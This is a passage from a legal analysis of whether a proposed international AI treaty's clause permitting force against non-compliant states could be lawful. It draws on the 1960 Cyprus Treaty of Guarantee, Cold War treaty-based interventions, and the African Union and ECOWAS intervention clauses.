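Once the one-year notice period ends, B's position should improve. MIRI's draft is meant to prevent that by keeping a state that has withdrawn "subject to Protective Actions". Its supporters could cite Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, under which the end of a treaty releases the parties from further performance "unless the treaty otherwise provides". Some treaty obligations do outlast membership. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing foreign investments for twenty years after a state leaves. B knew about the clause when it joined, so on this argument it accepted the risk of Protective Actions after withdrawal.

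The two clauses differ considerably, however. The energy treaty's protection covers investments made before the state left, and it ends on a known date. MIRI's clause has no end date and could apply to chips that B bought ten years after leaving. B would also face bombing, whereas a state that breaks its promise to investors may have to pay damages.

Even Hathaway and colleagues give this clause little support. They hold B to its consent because B also accepted a way of ending it. In the African treaties they use as models, a departing state must honor its obligations during the notice year and is free afterward. If B's consent continued after B had followed every exit rule, B could not end it on its own. On Crawford's distinction, such a consent is hard to describe as applying Article 2(4). From the day B's withdrawal takes effect, an adviser should treat B as a state that has not consented.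 If the other parties fear that B will leave with its chips, they can insist on the handover during the notice year, while B is still a member.

### What the most permissive authors would require

Hathaway and colleagues defend treaties in which a state accepts intervention in specified circumstances. They also recommend further protections against abuse, as best practices rather than conditions of validity. These protections are a sensible minimum for an AI coalition, because a clause that even supporters of such treaties would criticize is unlikely to persuade anyone else.

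The clause should expressly state that each party consents to force on its own territory. Article XII contains no such statement. In the Congo case, the court did not read the 1999 Lusaka ceasefire agreement as consent to Uganda's presence, even though the agreement set a timetable for foreign troops to leave. A court might be just as reluctant to find consent in a general authorization of Protective Actions. Hathaway and colleagues also advise drafters to specify whether states outside the treaty may join an operation. That wording could determine whether a hostile neighbor of B that never accepted the compute cap may help enforce it against B.

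It also needs a **defined trigger**. Hathaway and colleagues call the West African intervention protocol "dangerously broad", partly because it covers any other situation a council of member states chooses. Article XII's "credible evidence" test also gives the attacker wide discretion. If the trigger were, for example, an inspection report that a named facility had exceeded the cap, B would know much better what it was accepting.

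Hathaway and colleagues also want a **collective decision**, made by at least a majority vote after transparent deliberation, so that a powerful state can't use the treaty against a rival. They criticize the West African protocol because as few as four governments can approve an intervention, and they prefer a vote open to all members. Article XII would let a single government act without a vote.

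The remaining safeguards against abuse are a one-year delay on exit and a reporting requirement. The delay stops a government from leaving just as an operation begins, but still lets it leave later. The organization should report each intervention to the Security Council and justify it there. If A had to tell the Council that it was acting with B's consent, B's ambassador could reply at the same meeting that B had refused.

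## Cyprus and the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee

On July 20, 1974, Turkey landed troops in Cyprus and told the UN Security Council that it had the right to intervene under the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, which Cyprus had signed. Like Article XII of MIRI's draft, the clause Turkey cited lets a single government act without anyone's permission. Lawyers and diplomats had been arguing about the clause's meaning for ten years by then.

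### How the clause came about

Britain took over the administration of Cyprus from the Ottoman Empire in 1878 and made the island a crown colony in 1925. About 80 percent of the population spoke Greek and 18 percent Turkish. After the Second World War many Greek Cypriots wanted *enosis*, or union with Greece, and a guerrilla group called EOKA fought the British to get it. Turkey wanted to partition the island. In February 1959 the Greek and Turkish governments met in Zurich and agreed on an independent republic that could neither join another country nor split in two. Britain accepted the plan in London later that month.

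*The Cyprus Crisis 1974-75* (Thomas and Thomas, 1975) describes the constitution that followed. Thomas and Thomas, two American academics, wrote the paper after attending a symposium in Athens as guests of the host school. The Greek Cypriot president and the Turkish Cypriot vice president each had a veto over foreign affairs, defense and internal security. Greek Cypriots held 70 percent of the seats in parliament and Turkish Cypriots held 30 percent. The three outside governments presented the constitution and its treaties to the leaders of both communities, who accepted them with some reservations.

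Cyprus became independent on August 16, 1960, and signed the *Treaty of Guarantee* (1960) with Greece, Turkey and Britain the same day. Cyprus promised to respect its own constitution and not to join a union with any other state. The other three states guaranteed its independence and constitutional order, and agreed to prohibit activity aimed at union or partition.

Under Article IV, if the treaty is breached, the three guarantors must first consult one another about the "representations or measures" needed to make the parties observe it. If they cannot act together, each "reserves the right to take action", with the "sole aim" of restoring the state of affairs the treaty created. The treaty has no end date and no exit clause, and it names nobody to decide whether a breach has happened.

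### The dispute over "action"

Turkey has always said that "action" includes military action, while the Greek Cypriots have always said it means only peaceful steps. The ordinary meaning of the word covers both. The equally authoritative French phrase, *le droit d'agir* (the right to act), is just as broad. The word "measures" in the first step doesn't settle the question either, since the UN Charter uses it for sanctions in Article 41 and for armed force in Article 42.

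The purpose of the treaty favors Turkey. If a foreign army seized Cyprus, the guarantee would give the island little protection if the guarantors could only protest. But governments of the period could expressly authorize the use of troops when they wanted to. Britain's 1954 agreement with Egypt, for example, expressly let British forces return to the Suez Canal area after certain armed attacks.

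The verb "reserves" also weakens Turkey's case. A state normally reserves a right that it already has, so Article IV may leave each guarantor with only the rights it had under general international law. MIRI's statement that its agreement "acknowledges" a right to act has the same weakness. Turkey could reply that four governments were unlikely to write a clause with no effect.

The negotiators in Zurich kept no official record. *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus* (Kareklas, 2022) retells an account by Stephen Xydis, a scholar who interviewed the Greek delegates. Turkey proposed a draft that let a guarantor act alone without first finding out whether joint action was possible, and it wanted the text to mention "military" action. The Greeks objected that the Charter prohibited this, except perhaps under a Security Council decision. The negotiators settled on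 "action", which the Turks, but not the Greeks, still took to include force as a last resort.

This account comes from one side, and Kareklas, a Greek Cypriot scholar, argues that the Turkish operation was unlawful. It is still believable, partly because it helps the Greek case only to a limited extent. The delegates agreed on a word but understood it differently. Greek lawyers can say that Turkey asked for the word "military" and didn't get it, and Turkish lawyers can answer that Greece didn't get a ban on force either.

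The clause can also be read in light of the Charter. In January 1964 the Cypriot government consulted Elihu Lauterpacht, a British international lawyer, who advised that the treaty was valid but gave no right of armed intervention. On that reading, the treaty doesn't conflict with the peremptory ban on force because it doesn't authorize force.

Cyprus itself made the more drastic argument at the UN that the guarantee was void. Kareklas notes that its representatives never went on to argue that the whole 1960 settlement was void. They had good reason not to, because a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm when it is concluded is entirely void, so Cyprus would also have lost the guarantors' promises to respect its independence and to oppose partition. A state that regretted joining an AI treaty would face a similar choice if it valued the compute caps but feared the strike clause.

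Turkey answered the Charter objection with the narrow reading of Article 2(4), saying that its force restored the independence of Cyprus and so was not directed against that independence. Suiçmez (2025) defends this position in *Evaluation of The 1974 Cyprus Peace Operation*, arguing that Turkey used force against a regime that was trying to abolish the republic, not against the republic itself. Suiçmez is a theologian and doctoral student in law at a university in northern Cyprus, and the article is more useful as a statement of the Turkish case than as legal authority.

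The argument would be much stronger if the lawful government had invited Turkey to intervene. Suiçmez relies heavily on a speech in which Makarios, the president whom the 1974 coup overthrew, told the Security Council that Greece had invaded Cyprus. But asking the Council for help is different from inviting Turkish troops, and Thomas and Thomas found no invitation from the governing authorities of Cyprus.

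Thomas and Thomas also considered whether Turkey could plead self-defense instead of relying on the treaty. Under traditional law, a state could protect its own nationals abroad, but the Turkish Cypriots were citizens of Cyprus. Collective self-defense against Greece would, on the usual view, have required a request from Cyprus. Turkey therefore depended on Article IV.

Even Greek scholars disagreed about whether a treaty could permit intervention. Tenekides wrote in 1963 that international law accepts intervention under a freely made treaty as an exception, while Constantopoulos thought the Charter prohibited it. In Britain, members of a House of Commons committee asked the foreign secretary after the 1974 war whether Britain had a right to use force under Article IV. He replied, "I dare say legally we had". The committee's 1976 report concluded more firmly that Britain had had a legal right,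 a moral obligation and the military capacity to intervene. Hugh Foot, who had signed the treaty for Britain, told the House of Lords in 1983 of his "dismay and shame" that his country had failed to honor its undertaking.

### The Security Council debate of 1963–64

In 1963 Makarios proposed to remove some of the Turkish Cypriots' constitutional privileges and to end the Treaty of Guarantee. The Turkish Cypriots refused, and fighting broke out in December. Cyprus, fearing a Turkish invasion, took the matter to the Security Council, which met on December 27. Britain then called a conference in London. It did not accept Makarios's claim that the constitution no longer bound Cyprus, or Turkey's claim that Turkey should invade under the treaty. The conference failed, and the Council took up the question again in February.

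Cyprus's foreign minister, Spyros Kyprianou, argued that Article IV violated both the sovereign equality of states and the ban on force, and that the Charter prevailed over it under Article 103. He also said others had "foisted" the constitution on Cyprus, and called the 1960 agreements unequal treaties. Thomas and Thomas doubt that last argument, because it would let any small state challenge any treaty it had made with a powerful one. Coercion by threats of force is recognized as invalidating a treaty, but a weak bargaining position is not. A small country therefore could not escape an AI treaty's strike clause by arguing that it joined because the United States and China insisted.

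Diplomats even disagreed about who could speak for the island. Turkey asked the UN Security Council to hear Rauf Denktash as the representative of the Turkish Cypriot community. According to the record of the Council's meeting on February 27, 1964, the Soviet delegate objected that the Cypriot government was the only possible party. As a compromise, Morocco proposed inviting Denktash simply as someone with useful information.

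On March 4 the UN Security Council (1964) adopted Resolution 186, which recommended a peacekeeping force and asked all states to avoid actions or threats that might worsen the situation. Its preamble notes the parties' positions on the 1960 treaties and quotes Article 2(4) of the Charter. The resolution did not settle the legal question. Cyprus could read the quotation as a warning to Turkey, and Turkey could point out that the Council had been asked to reject the treaty and had not done so.

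Turkey prepared to invade that June. President Lyndon Johnson stopped the invasion with a letter saying that the United States could not agree to the use of American-supplied equipment in it. In August, Turkish aircraft bombed Greek Cypriot positions anyway. Turkey said it was protecting a Turkish Cypriot enclave under attack.

The General Assembly came closer to taking a side in December 1965, when it said in Resolution 2077 that Cyprus should enjoy full sovereignty "without any foreign intervention or interference". Thomas and Thomas read this as implying that the guarantee was invalid. But the vote was 47 to 5 with 54 abstentions, so the resolution is poor evidence of what states in general believed.

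### The coup and the two Turkish operations

On July 15, 1974, Greek officers commanding the Cypriot National Guard overthrew Makarios on the orders of the military junta in Athens. They installed Nicos Sampson, an EOKA leader, as president. Turkey's prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, flew to London on July 17 to propose joint action, but Britain declined. Turkish forces landed on July 20. Ecevit called the landing "an act to put an end to invasion".

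The Security Council adopted Resolution 353 the same day, calling for a ceasefire and demanding an immediate end to foreign military intervention that violated the sovereignty, independence and territorial integrity of Cyprus. The Council did not specify whose intervention it meant. It also asked for the withdrawal of foreign troops present "otherwise than under the authority of international agreements", which let Turkey argue that its own troops were there under the Treaty of Guarantee.

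The coup and the Greek junta soon collapsed. Glafkos Clerides replaced Sampson as acting president of Cyprus. At talks in Geneva in August, Turkey demanded a federation in which a Turkish Cypriot state would hold 34 percent of the island, and offered a system of cantons as an alternative. The talks broke down on August 14, and the Turkish army began a second advance that day. By Thomas and Thomas's figures, the advance left the army holding 40 percent of Cyprus and drove some 200,000 Greek Cypriots from their homes. On August 16 the Council recorded its "formal disapproval" of the unilateral military actions against Cyprus.

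### The trigger and the "sole aim"

Even if Turkey was right that "action" included force, it would still have to show that the conditions for acting alone existed and that its forces did only what the treaty allowed.

Greece plainly breached the treaty by overthrowing the government of Cyprus, whose independence it had guaranteed. Clerides later wrote that the plotters hoped to negotiate with Turkey, unite most of the island with Greece and concede the rest, and never meant to declare union on their own. That plan would have broken the treaty's bans on both union and partition.

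Whether Turkey met the duty to consult is more doubtful. Article IV requires the three guarantors to consult one another, and Turkey talked only to Britain. An American official, Joseph Sisco, carried messages between Ankara and Athens, but Kareklas denies that this was the consultation the treaty required. Ecevit said that Turkey had tried everything else first. Kareklas has the better argument on the wording. Yet the clause was badly designed for these events, because it required Turkey to consult Greece, whose government had just staged the coup, and set no deadline after which talks would count as failed. MIRI's Article XII avoids the delay by requiring no consultation before a strike, though that also removes a possible check on a mistaken strike.

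The Turkish case is weakest on the "sole aim" requirement. Ecevit would not say whether he meant to restore Makarios. A Turkish statement issued just after the landing said the purpose was to protect the lives and property of Turkish Cypriots, and even of many Greek Cypriots. That purpose was humane, but Article IV allows action only to restore the constitutional order. The first operation might still meet the requirement, since removing Sampson was a necessary step toward restoring that order.

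The second operation is much harder to defend, since Sampson had already gone. Turkey could fairly say that Clerides's government was not the one the 1960 constitution provided for, because the power-sharing arrangements had broken down in 1963. But Turkey wanted a federation, which would have been a new order, rather than a return to those arrangements. Its army then divided an island that Turkey had promised not to partition, and in February 1975 Turkey announced a federated Turkish Cypriot state in the area it held.

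Vedat Celik, who spoke for the Turkish Cypriots at the Security Council in 1975, replied that Makarios had destroyed the constitution in 1963. If it was beyond repair, Turkey had a further problem, because it could not achieve the only aim the treaty permitted. Suiçmez also holds that nobody could have restored such a broken system, and uses this to excuse Turkey for not restoring it. The system's collapse is a reason to negotiate a new settlement, but it does not enlarge a right that the treaty gave for only one purpose.

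### What the case is worth as a precedent

No court has decided whether Article IV allowed force. The European Court of Human Rights later held Turkey responsible for keeping Greek Cypriots from their property in the north, but it relied on Turkey's control of the area and did not need to decide whether the invasion was lawful. Kareklas suggests that the parties should have taken their dispute to the tribunal provided for in the Treaty of Establishment, which they signed on the same day as the Treaty of Guarantee. That tribunal would have had one member from each of the four governments and an independent chair. But the text in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1960) limits the tribunal to questions about "this Treaty", the Treaty of Establishment, and the drafters did not include a similar clause in the Treaty of Guarantee.

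UN resolutions can only partly fill the gap. The Security Council can demand a ceasefire without deciding who broke the law, which is roughly what it did in Resolution 353. Kareklas concludes from the resolutions that the invasion was illegal, but concedes that they do not expressly say so. The "formal disapproval" of August 16 is stronger, but it does not interpret Article IV either. Suiçmez overreaches in the other direction by treating a later UN settlement plan, with two constituent states, as proof that Turkey had been right. That plan proposed a future constitution, which cannot show that an invasion thirty years earlier was lawful.

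The reactions of other states and institutions suggest that the two operations should be judged separately. According to Kareklas, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe described the first landing as the exercise of a treaty right, and the member states abandoned that view after the second. The Assembly is made up of national parliamentarians, so its opinion is not that of their governments. A House of Commons paper from 1986–87 called the occupation from August 1974 onward illegal under the 1960 treaties, the Charter and general international law.

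The parties to a treaty can settle what it means through later practice they agree on, but the four parties to this treaty have never agreed. Cyprus is therefore strong evidence that a guarantor may not use such a clause to impose a new order, but it does not prove that states can, or cannot, confer a right to use force by treaty.

### Two lessons for drafters

A treaty may need a vague verb to get signed. Greece and Turkey could both accept "action", and the same vagueness later allowed Lauterpacht to read the treaty as valid. But they found out what they had agreed to only in the middle of a war. Article XII of MIRI's draft largely avoids this problem by listing the military destruction of AI hardware among the permitted measures. However, this means no judge could save the article by reading "Protective Actions" as peaceful. A drafter who authorizes force this explicitly should also specify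 when the operation must end.

Cyprus also shows how letting each party act alone can leave one state to judge both the breach and the response. Of the three guarantors, Greece broke the treaty, Britain stayed out, and Turkey, forty miles from the island and with its own interests there, decided for itself what the treaty required. Nobody else had the authority to say that the breach had ended when Sampson fell, or that the Turkish army should then leave. Article XII gives each party much the same freedom. The collective vote that Hathaway and colleagues recommend would work better in a case like this if it excluded the suspected violator and had a short deadline. The clause should also let someone other than the attacking state declare the operation over.

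## Cold War claims of a treaty right to intervene

Turkey could at least cite a clause about taking action in Cyprus. The Soviet Union and the United States also claimed treaty rights to send troops into smaller countries during the Cold War, but most of the clauses they cited covered other situations, such as an attack from outside. Two older treaties addressed intervention much more directly.

### Cuba and Persia

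The United States occupied Cuba after the Spanish-American War of 1898. In 1901 Congress passed the Platt Amendment, which let the president hand over the island only once Cuba had accepted certain terms in its constitution. According to the US National Archives, the Cubans did so reluctantly, and Cuba virtually became an American protectorate. The two countries repeated the terms in their 1903 treaty. In Article III, which the US State Department reproduces, Cuba "consents that the United States may exercise the right to intervene" to preserve Cuban independence and maintain an adequate government.

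That wording makes Cuba's consent explicit, but that consent was hardly free, because its constitutional convention had accepted the terms while American troops still occupied the island.

Even with this clause, the United States did not rely on the treaty alone when it intervened in 1906. Cuba's president, Tomás Estrada Palma, faced an armed revolt, asked for American troops and then resigned. The United States governed Cuba until 1909. In 1934 it gave up the right to intervene. American Foreign Relations' *Loans and Debt Resolution* recounts that the two countries ended all of the treaty that year except the article on naval bases.

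Soviet Russia obtained a similar right in Persia, now Iran, in 1921. Article 6 of the League of Nations' *Treaty of Friendship between Persia and the Russian Socialist Federal Soviet Republic* (1922) let Russia send in troops if, for example, another power tried to use Persia as a base against Russia. Russia first had to ask Persia to remove the danger, and had to withdraw its troops once the danger had passed.

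The Persian parliament thought Article 6 was vague. To get the treaty ratified, the Soviet envoy in Tehran explained in a letter that the article applied only to preparations for "a considerable armed attack" by supporters of the overthrown tsarist regime or their foreign backers. Under the modern law of treaties, such an exchange of letters helps to determine what a clause means.

The letter did not protect Iran in 1941. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Russia ii. Iranian-Soviet Relations (1917-1991)*, Moscow sent three notes that summer demanding the expulsion of German agents, then invaded on August 25, citing Article 6. Germany was not trying to restore the tsars, so the invasion was much easier to justify under the article than under the letter. Britain, which had no such clause, invaded from the south at the same time. A government that wants to narrow a strike clause should therefore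 insist on changing the clause itself, because a more powerful party may ignore a side letter.

Iran tried for decades to escape Article 6, which had no end date. When the Soviet Union joined the League of Nations in 1934, Iran argued that membership made the clause unnecessary, but Moscow refused to drop it. In July 1950, AP's *"Threat" to Persia* reported the Shah's view that the clause covered only tsarist exiles. *From Friendship to Enmity* (Yeşilbursa, 2020) describes how Iran later denounced Articles 5 and 6 during a dispute over its military ties with the United States. Iran repudiated both articles again after the 1979 revolution.

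Michael Reisman defended that result in *Termination of the USSR's Treaty Right of Intervention in Iran* (1980). Besides the argument from peremptory norms, he suggested that the UN Charter, as a later and incompatible treaty, might have ended Article 6. That objection would not apply to an AI treaty, which would come after the Charter. But Reisman added that Article 103, the Charter's priority rule, applies regardless of which treaty came first.

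### Hungary and Czechoslovakia

The Soviet Union and seven other communist states signed the Warsaw Pact in 1955. They promised to help any member that suffered an armed attack in Europe, citing the right of collective self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter. The Pact gave them no right to use force against a member's own government. Kunig notes in *Intervention, Prohibition of* that Article 8 of the Pact stated the principle of non-intervention.

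On October 23, 1956, an uprising began in Budapest. Soviet troops stationed in Hungary entered the city the next morning. The written request for their help was dated October 24, but András Hegedüs signed it several days later, when he was no longer prime minister. The new prime minister, Imre Nagy, demanded that the troops leave. On November 1, he announced that Hungary was leaving the Warsaw Pact and asked the UN to help protect the country's neutrality.

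A larger Soviet force attacked on November 4. That morning János Kádár announced a rival government and appealed for Soviet help. Soviet diplomats told the UN that their troops were in Hungary under the Warsaw Pact and were helping the Hungarian government against a counterrevolution.

Nagy's withdrawal from the Pact may have broken the treaty, which was to last twenty years and had no early exit clause. But a breach would not have given Moscow a right to overthrow Hungary's government. The General Assembly called on the Soviet Union to stop its attack and withdraw. In September 1957 it condemned the Soviet Union by 60 votes to 10, with 10 abstentions, for depriving Hungary of its liberty and political independence.

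The Soviet claim of an invitation was also weak in Czechoslovakia. On the night of August 20, 1968, troops from the Soviet Union and other Warsaw Pact members invaded to stop Communist Party leader Alexander Dubček's reforms. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Czechoslovak party and government leaders had asked for help, but did not name them. It also said the invasion was consistent with the right of collective self-defense in the alliance treaties. The Czechoslovak party leadership said that the president, the prime minister and Dubček had known nothing about the invasion.

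In 1992, Russia released a letter in which five hardline party officials had secretly asked Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, to intervene. None of them was entitled to invite foreign troops without the government's consent.

In September 1968 the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* offered a broader justification, later known as the Brezhnev Doctrine. It argued that a socialist country's sovereignty could not outweigh the interests of socialism as a whole, so the other socialist states had a duty to defend the system wherever it was in danger. The doctrine treated a country's internal politics as a danger to its allies, so it did not require an armed attack. A coalition could use much the same reasoning to justify bombing a member's data center on the grounds that an unsafe AI would endanger everyone.

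The Pact's members disagreed about the invasion. Romania refused to take part and condemned it, while Albania, which had long since stopped participating, formally left the Pact. The Soviet Union therefore could not show that the parties had agreed on an interpretation allowing force. In December 1989 the governments of the five invading states jointly condemned the operation as interference in Czechoslovakia's internal affairs.

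The General Assembly never voted on the 1968 invasion. After the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution, the Czechoslovak government, by then under occupation, asked the Council to drop the matter. The lack of an Assembly resolution therefore does not show that other states accepted the Soviet argument.

### Afghanistan

The Soviet Union signed a friendship treaty with Afghanistan's new communist government in December 1978. Under Article 4, the two countries would consult and take "by agreement" appropriate measures to protect their security, independence and territorial integrity. Those measures could have included sending troops, but only if both governments agreed when the need arose. The two countries also promised in the treaty not to interfere in each other's internal affairs.

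Moscow therefore needed a request, and it had received several. During 1979 Nur Muhammad Taraki and then Hafizullah Amin, who overthrew him in September, asked for Soviet troops to help against a growing rebellion. The Soviet leadership at first refused to send a large force, but changed its mind in late December. On December 27 Soviet commandos killed Amin. Babrak Karmal, whom the Soviet Union installed in his place, then broadcast a request for help.

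The Soviet Union justified its intervention in Afghanistan by citing the two countries' friendship treaty, Afghan requests for military help, and collective self-defense against outside support for the rebels. Amin's requests are the best evidence for the Soviet case, but he had asked for troops to protect his government, and the Soviet troops killed him and replaced it. Karmal's request came too late to justify the operation that brought him to power.

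The General Assembly deplored the intervention and called for the immediate withdrawal of foreign troops. In *Legal Responses to the Afghan/Iranian Crises* (1980), a speaker at the American Society of International Law said that the illegality of the Soviet action was "not so perfectly obvious", but the chairman and the other speakers disagreed.

The American legal adviser Roberts Owen thought the friendship treaty would be void if it supported the invasion. But the treaty required the parties to agree on each measure, so it did not have to be read as supporting the invasion. Most governments could condemn the invasion without deciding whether the treaty was valid.

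### Grenada

On October 19, 1983, soldiers in Grenada killed the prime minister, Maurice Bishop, after a split in the ruling party, and a military council took power. American troops landed six days later with forces from several Caribbean states. The United States justified the intervention partly by citing a request from the Organization of Eastern Caribbean States (OECS), a group of small islands that included Grenada. The United States had also cited a regional treaty to justify its 1962 naval quarantine of Cuba.

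Article 8 of the 1981 OECS treaty covered collective defense against external aggression, including attacks by mercenaries. It referred to self-defense under the UN Charter and did not mention restoring order after a coup. The OECS also said that Grenada's military buildup threatened its neighbors. That claim was closer to the terms of Article 8, but no one had attacked them.

The treaty also required decisions to be unanimous among the members present and later approved by any that were absent, but Grenada had taken no part in the decision. The United States, Barbados and Jamaica, which supplied most of the troops, did not belong to the organization. Grenada might have consented to action by its treaty partners when it signed, but that consent is hard to extend to three outside states the treaty did not mention.

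The United States also cited a request from the governor-general, Paul Scoon, who represented the British monarch as Grenada's head of state. His letter was dated October 24, the day before the landing, but he apparently signed it only after the troops arrived. He maintained that he had already asked for help orally. The United States argued that his request carried weight because nobody else could plausibly speak for Grenada. But his role was largely ceremonial, and lawyers disagreed about whether his powers grew when the government collapsed.

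The third ground was the safety of American citizens on the island, including several hundred medical students. Wippman reports that most states found none of these arguments persuasive, separately or together. The General Assembly deplored the invasion as a flagrant violation of international law.

### Panama

Panama is the only one of these Cold War cases in which the treaty terms expressly mentioned force inside the other country. In 1977 the United States agreed to hand over the Panama Canal by the end of 1999. The main treaty gave the United States primary responsibility for defending the canal until then. In a second treaty, the two countries promised to keep the canal permanently neutral.

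Many US senators feared losing control of the canal, so the Senate attached a condition to its approval of the neutrality treaty. The DeConcini condition, named after the senator who proposed it, let either country act independently if the canal was closed or its operations were disrupted. The permitted steps included "the use of military force in the Republic of Panama". After protests from Panama, the Senate added a statement to the main treaty that American action would aim only to keep the canal open, neutral, secure and accessible, and could not be interpreted as a right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs. Panama declared in its own ratification document that it would reject any attempt at such intervention.

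Relations with Panama's military ruler, Manuel Noriega, worsened after he annulled an election in May 1989 that his opponent, Guillermo Endara, had apparently won. On December 16 Panamanian soldiers killed an American marine. The United States invaded four days later, removed Noriega and took him to Florida for trial on drug charges.

President George H. W. Bush said the invasion of Panama aimed to protect Americans, defend democracy, combat drug trafficking and protect the canal treaties. His administration relied on self-defense at the UN and cited Endara's approval. Endara learned of the invasion only hours before it started and took the oath of office on an American base. He had a better claim than Noriega to represent the voters, but he did not control the country, and the operation was already under way when he became president.

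The facts did not support the treaty argument, because the canal was operating normally until the invasion closed it for about a day. Even if Noriega had posed a future danger to the canal, replacing him went far beyond reopening it, and the Senate's later statement seemed to rule out intervening for that purpose.

In this dispute, Louis Henkin argued that a treaty right to invade Panama would be void. The passage that Hathaway and colleagues quote begins "Even if Panama and the United States had concluded such a treaty", so this argument was an alternative to the simpler one that the canal treaties did not permit the invasion.

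### What other states rejected

The Security Council considered draft resolutions critical of each of the five interventions, and the intervening power vetoed every draft. Britain and France also voted against the Panama draft. The votes below are listed in the order for, against, abstaining. Yugoslavia did not take part in the Council's 1956 vote. The Assembly figures are for its first resolution on each invasion.

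| Intervention | Treaty cited | Security Council draft | General Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 1956 | Warsaw Pact | 9–1–0 | 50–8–15 |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Warsaw Pact | 10–2–3 | No vote |
| Afghanistan, 1979 | 1978 friendship treaty | 13–2–0 | 104–18–18 |
| Grenada, 1983 | 1981 OECS treaty | 11–1–3 | 108–9–27 |
| Panama, 1989 | 1977 canal treaties | 10–4–1 | 75–20–40 |

These numbers measure disapproval but are weak evidence of the reasons for it. Wippman warns that Cold War loyalties strongly influenced how states reacted to interventions. The smaller majority on Panama does not show that the United States had a better treaty argument there than in Grenada, because some governments may have been glad that Noriega was removed.

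An opponent of strike clauses could still read the record as a rejection of treaty-based intervention in principle. The stronger evidence for this reading is Owen's advice on Afghanistan, in which a major power's chief international lawyer treated such a clause as void. In all five cases, the intervening state also claimed an invitation, self-defense or both, which suggests that it did not trust the treaty to be enough. This evidence is fairly weak, because lawyers routinely give several arguments in case one fails.

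The General Assembly's 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations further supports this reading. Adopted without a vote, it denies states any right to intervene in another's affairs "for any reason whatever". Read literally, this would exclude a treaty right too. But Kritsiotis, in the opening chapter of his book with colleagues, points out that the declaration does not mention consent. Its drafters may have thought it obvious that invited help was not intervention. If so, the declaration leaves open whether a state can give the invitation years in advance.

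On a narrower reading, states rejected only these particular uses of treaties. Wippman finds that critics of the Soviet interventions attacked the invitations as manufactured or coerced, while critics of the invasion of Grenada questioned the authority of the officials who gave them. The critics did not dispute that genuine consent from the proper authorities could make an intervention lawful. In 1964, for example, President Julius Nyerere of Tanganyika asked British troops to help put down an army mutiny, and their intervention drew little reaction at the UN.

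The resolution on Panama also supports the narrower reading. In it, the General Assembly both condemned the invasion and demanded strict observance of the canal treaties. Governments that considered those treaties void would have had little reason to demand this. But the resolution did not specifically approve the DeConcini condition, so it does not prove that states accepted a treaty right to use force.

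The narrower reading fits the evidence better, but it helps an AI coalition less than it might seem to. Nyerere invited British troops during the mutiny, so his case shows only that states accept ad hoc consent. A test of advance consent would need a treaty that expressly allowed force, facts that met its conditions, and a functioning government that objected when the troops came. Hungary had an objecting government but no suitable clause, and Panama had an express clause whose conditions were not met.

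The Cold War record therefore does not prove that a strike clause is void, but none of these five cases shows that other states will accept an attack because the target once signed a treaty. A coalition that relied on Article XII would have to persuade other governments that a treaty can replace the consent of the government whose territory is under attack, which none of these interventions established.

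## The African Union and ECOWAS clauses and Article 53 of the UN Charter

Two African organizations have treaties that let them send troops into a member state without its government's consent at the time. The African Union (AU) may intervene to stop mass atrocities. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) may intervene after a coup and for several other reasons. Article 53 of the UN Charter prohibits regional bodies from taking enforcement action without the Security Council's authorization. Lawyers disagree about whether force that a member agreed to in advance counts as enforcement action.

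### The African Union's right to intervene

The AU replaced the Organization of African Unity (OAU), whose charter barred interference in members' internal affairs. Neither the OAU nor the Security Council stopped the Rwandan genocide of 1994. The OAU later set up a panel to investigate the genocide and the failure to enforce the Genocide Convention (Kioko, 2003, *The right of intervention under the African Union's Constitutive Act*). In 2000, African leaders included a right of intervention in the AU's founding treaty.

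Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act allows the Union to intervene in a member state in "grave circumstances, namely war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity". The Assembly, made up of the members' heads of state and government, decides whether to intervene. If it can't reach consensus, two-thirds of all members must agree, currently 37 of 55. Unlike a party to MIRI's draft, a member can't act alone under Article 4(h), because the Act also prohibits members from using force against one another.

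Article 4(j) lets a member ask the Union to intervene "in order to restore peace and security". Such a request is ad hoc consent, so the intervention would probably be lawful even without the article.

Nobody has used Article 4(h) to send troops, so its interpretation rests mostly on scholarship. *Re-assessing the (Continued) Need for UN Security Council Authorisation* (Svicevic, 2020) describes three readings. Under the most widely supported one, members consented to intervention in advance by ratifying the Act, which they all did without reservations. Other scholars see the article as an African version of the "responsibility to protect", the principle that other states should act when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities. This reading makes the intervention coercive, which brings it within Article 53. Christian Wyse has proposed the third reading, collective self-defense,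 but a government that massacres its own citizens has not launched the armed attack from abroad that self-defense requires.

Erika de Wet accepts advance consent but thinks the host government must confirm it at the time of the intervention. Svicevic objects that a government committing atrocities could then refuse, which would leave the AU dependent on the Security Council again. Article 4(h) would also add little to Article 4(j). The AU would lose a lot if de Wet is right, but that doesn't mean international law lets it intervene on advance consent alone.

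AU members have been reluctant to widen the grounds for intervention. In 2003 they adopted an amendment that would add "a serious threat to legitimate order". Libya had proposed the even broader term "unrest". Critics asked whether peaceful demonstrations could qualify as a serious threat. By July 2019, only 30 of the 55 members had ratified the amendment, well short of the two-thirds required for it to enter into force. Governments that accepted intervention against genocide were evidently less willing to accept it on an undefined ground. An AI treaty that allows force against "activities aimed at" superintelligence may meet the same reluctance.

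### The ECOWAS protocol

ECOWAS adopted a broader clause in 1999, after its troops had fought in Liberia and Sierra Leone. Article 25 of ECOWAS's *Protocol Relating to the Mechanism for Conflict Prevention, Management, Resolution* (1999) lists the situations in which the organization may act:

- aggression or conflict in a member state, or the threat of it;
- conflict between member states;
- internal conflict that threatens a humanitarian disaster or seriously threatens peace in the region;
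- serious and massive violations of human rights and the rule of law;
- the overthrow or attempted overthrow of a democratically elected government;
- any other situation that the Mediation and Security Council chooses.

That council has nine members. Six make a quorum, and two-thirds of those present can authorize an intervention, so as few as four governments can decide to send troops into another country. *Writing the Script?* (Hartmann and Striebinger 2015) notes that the council can do this against the target country's will.

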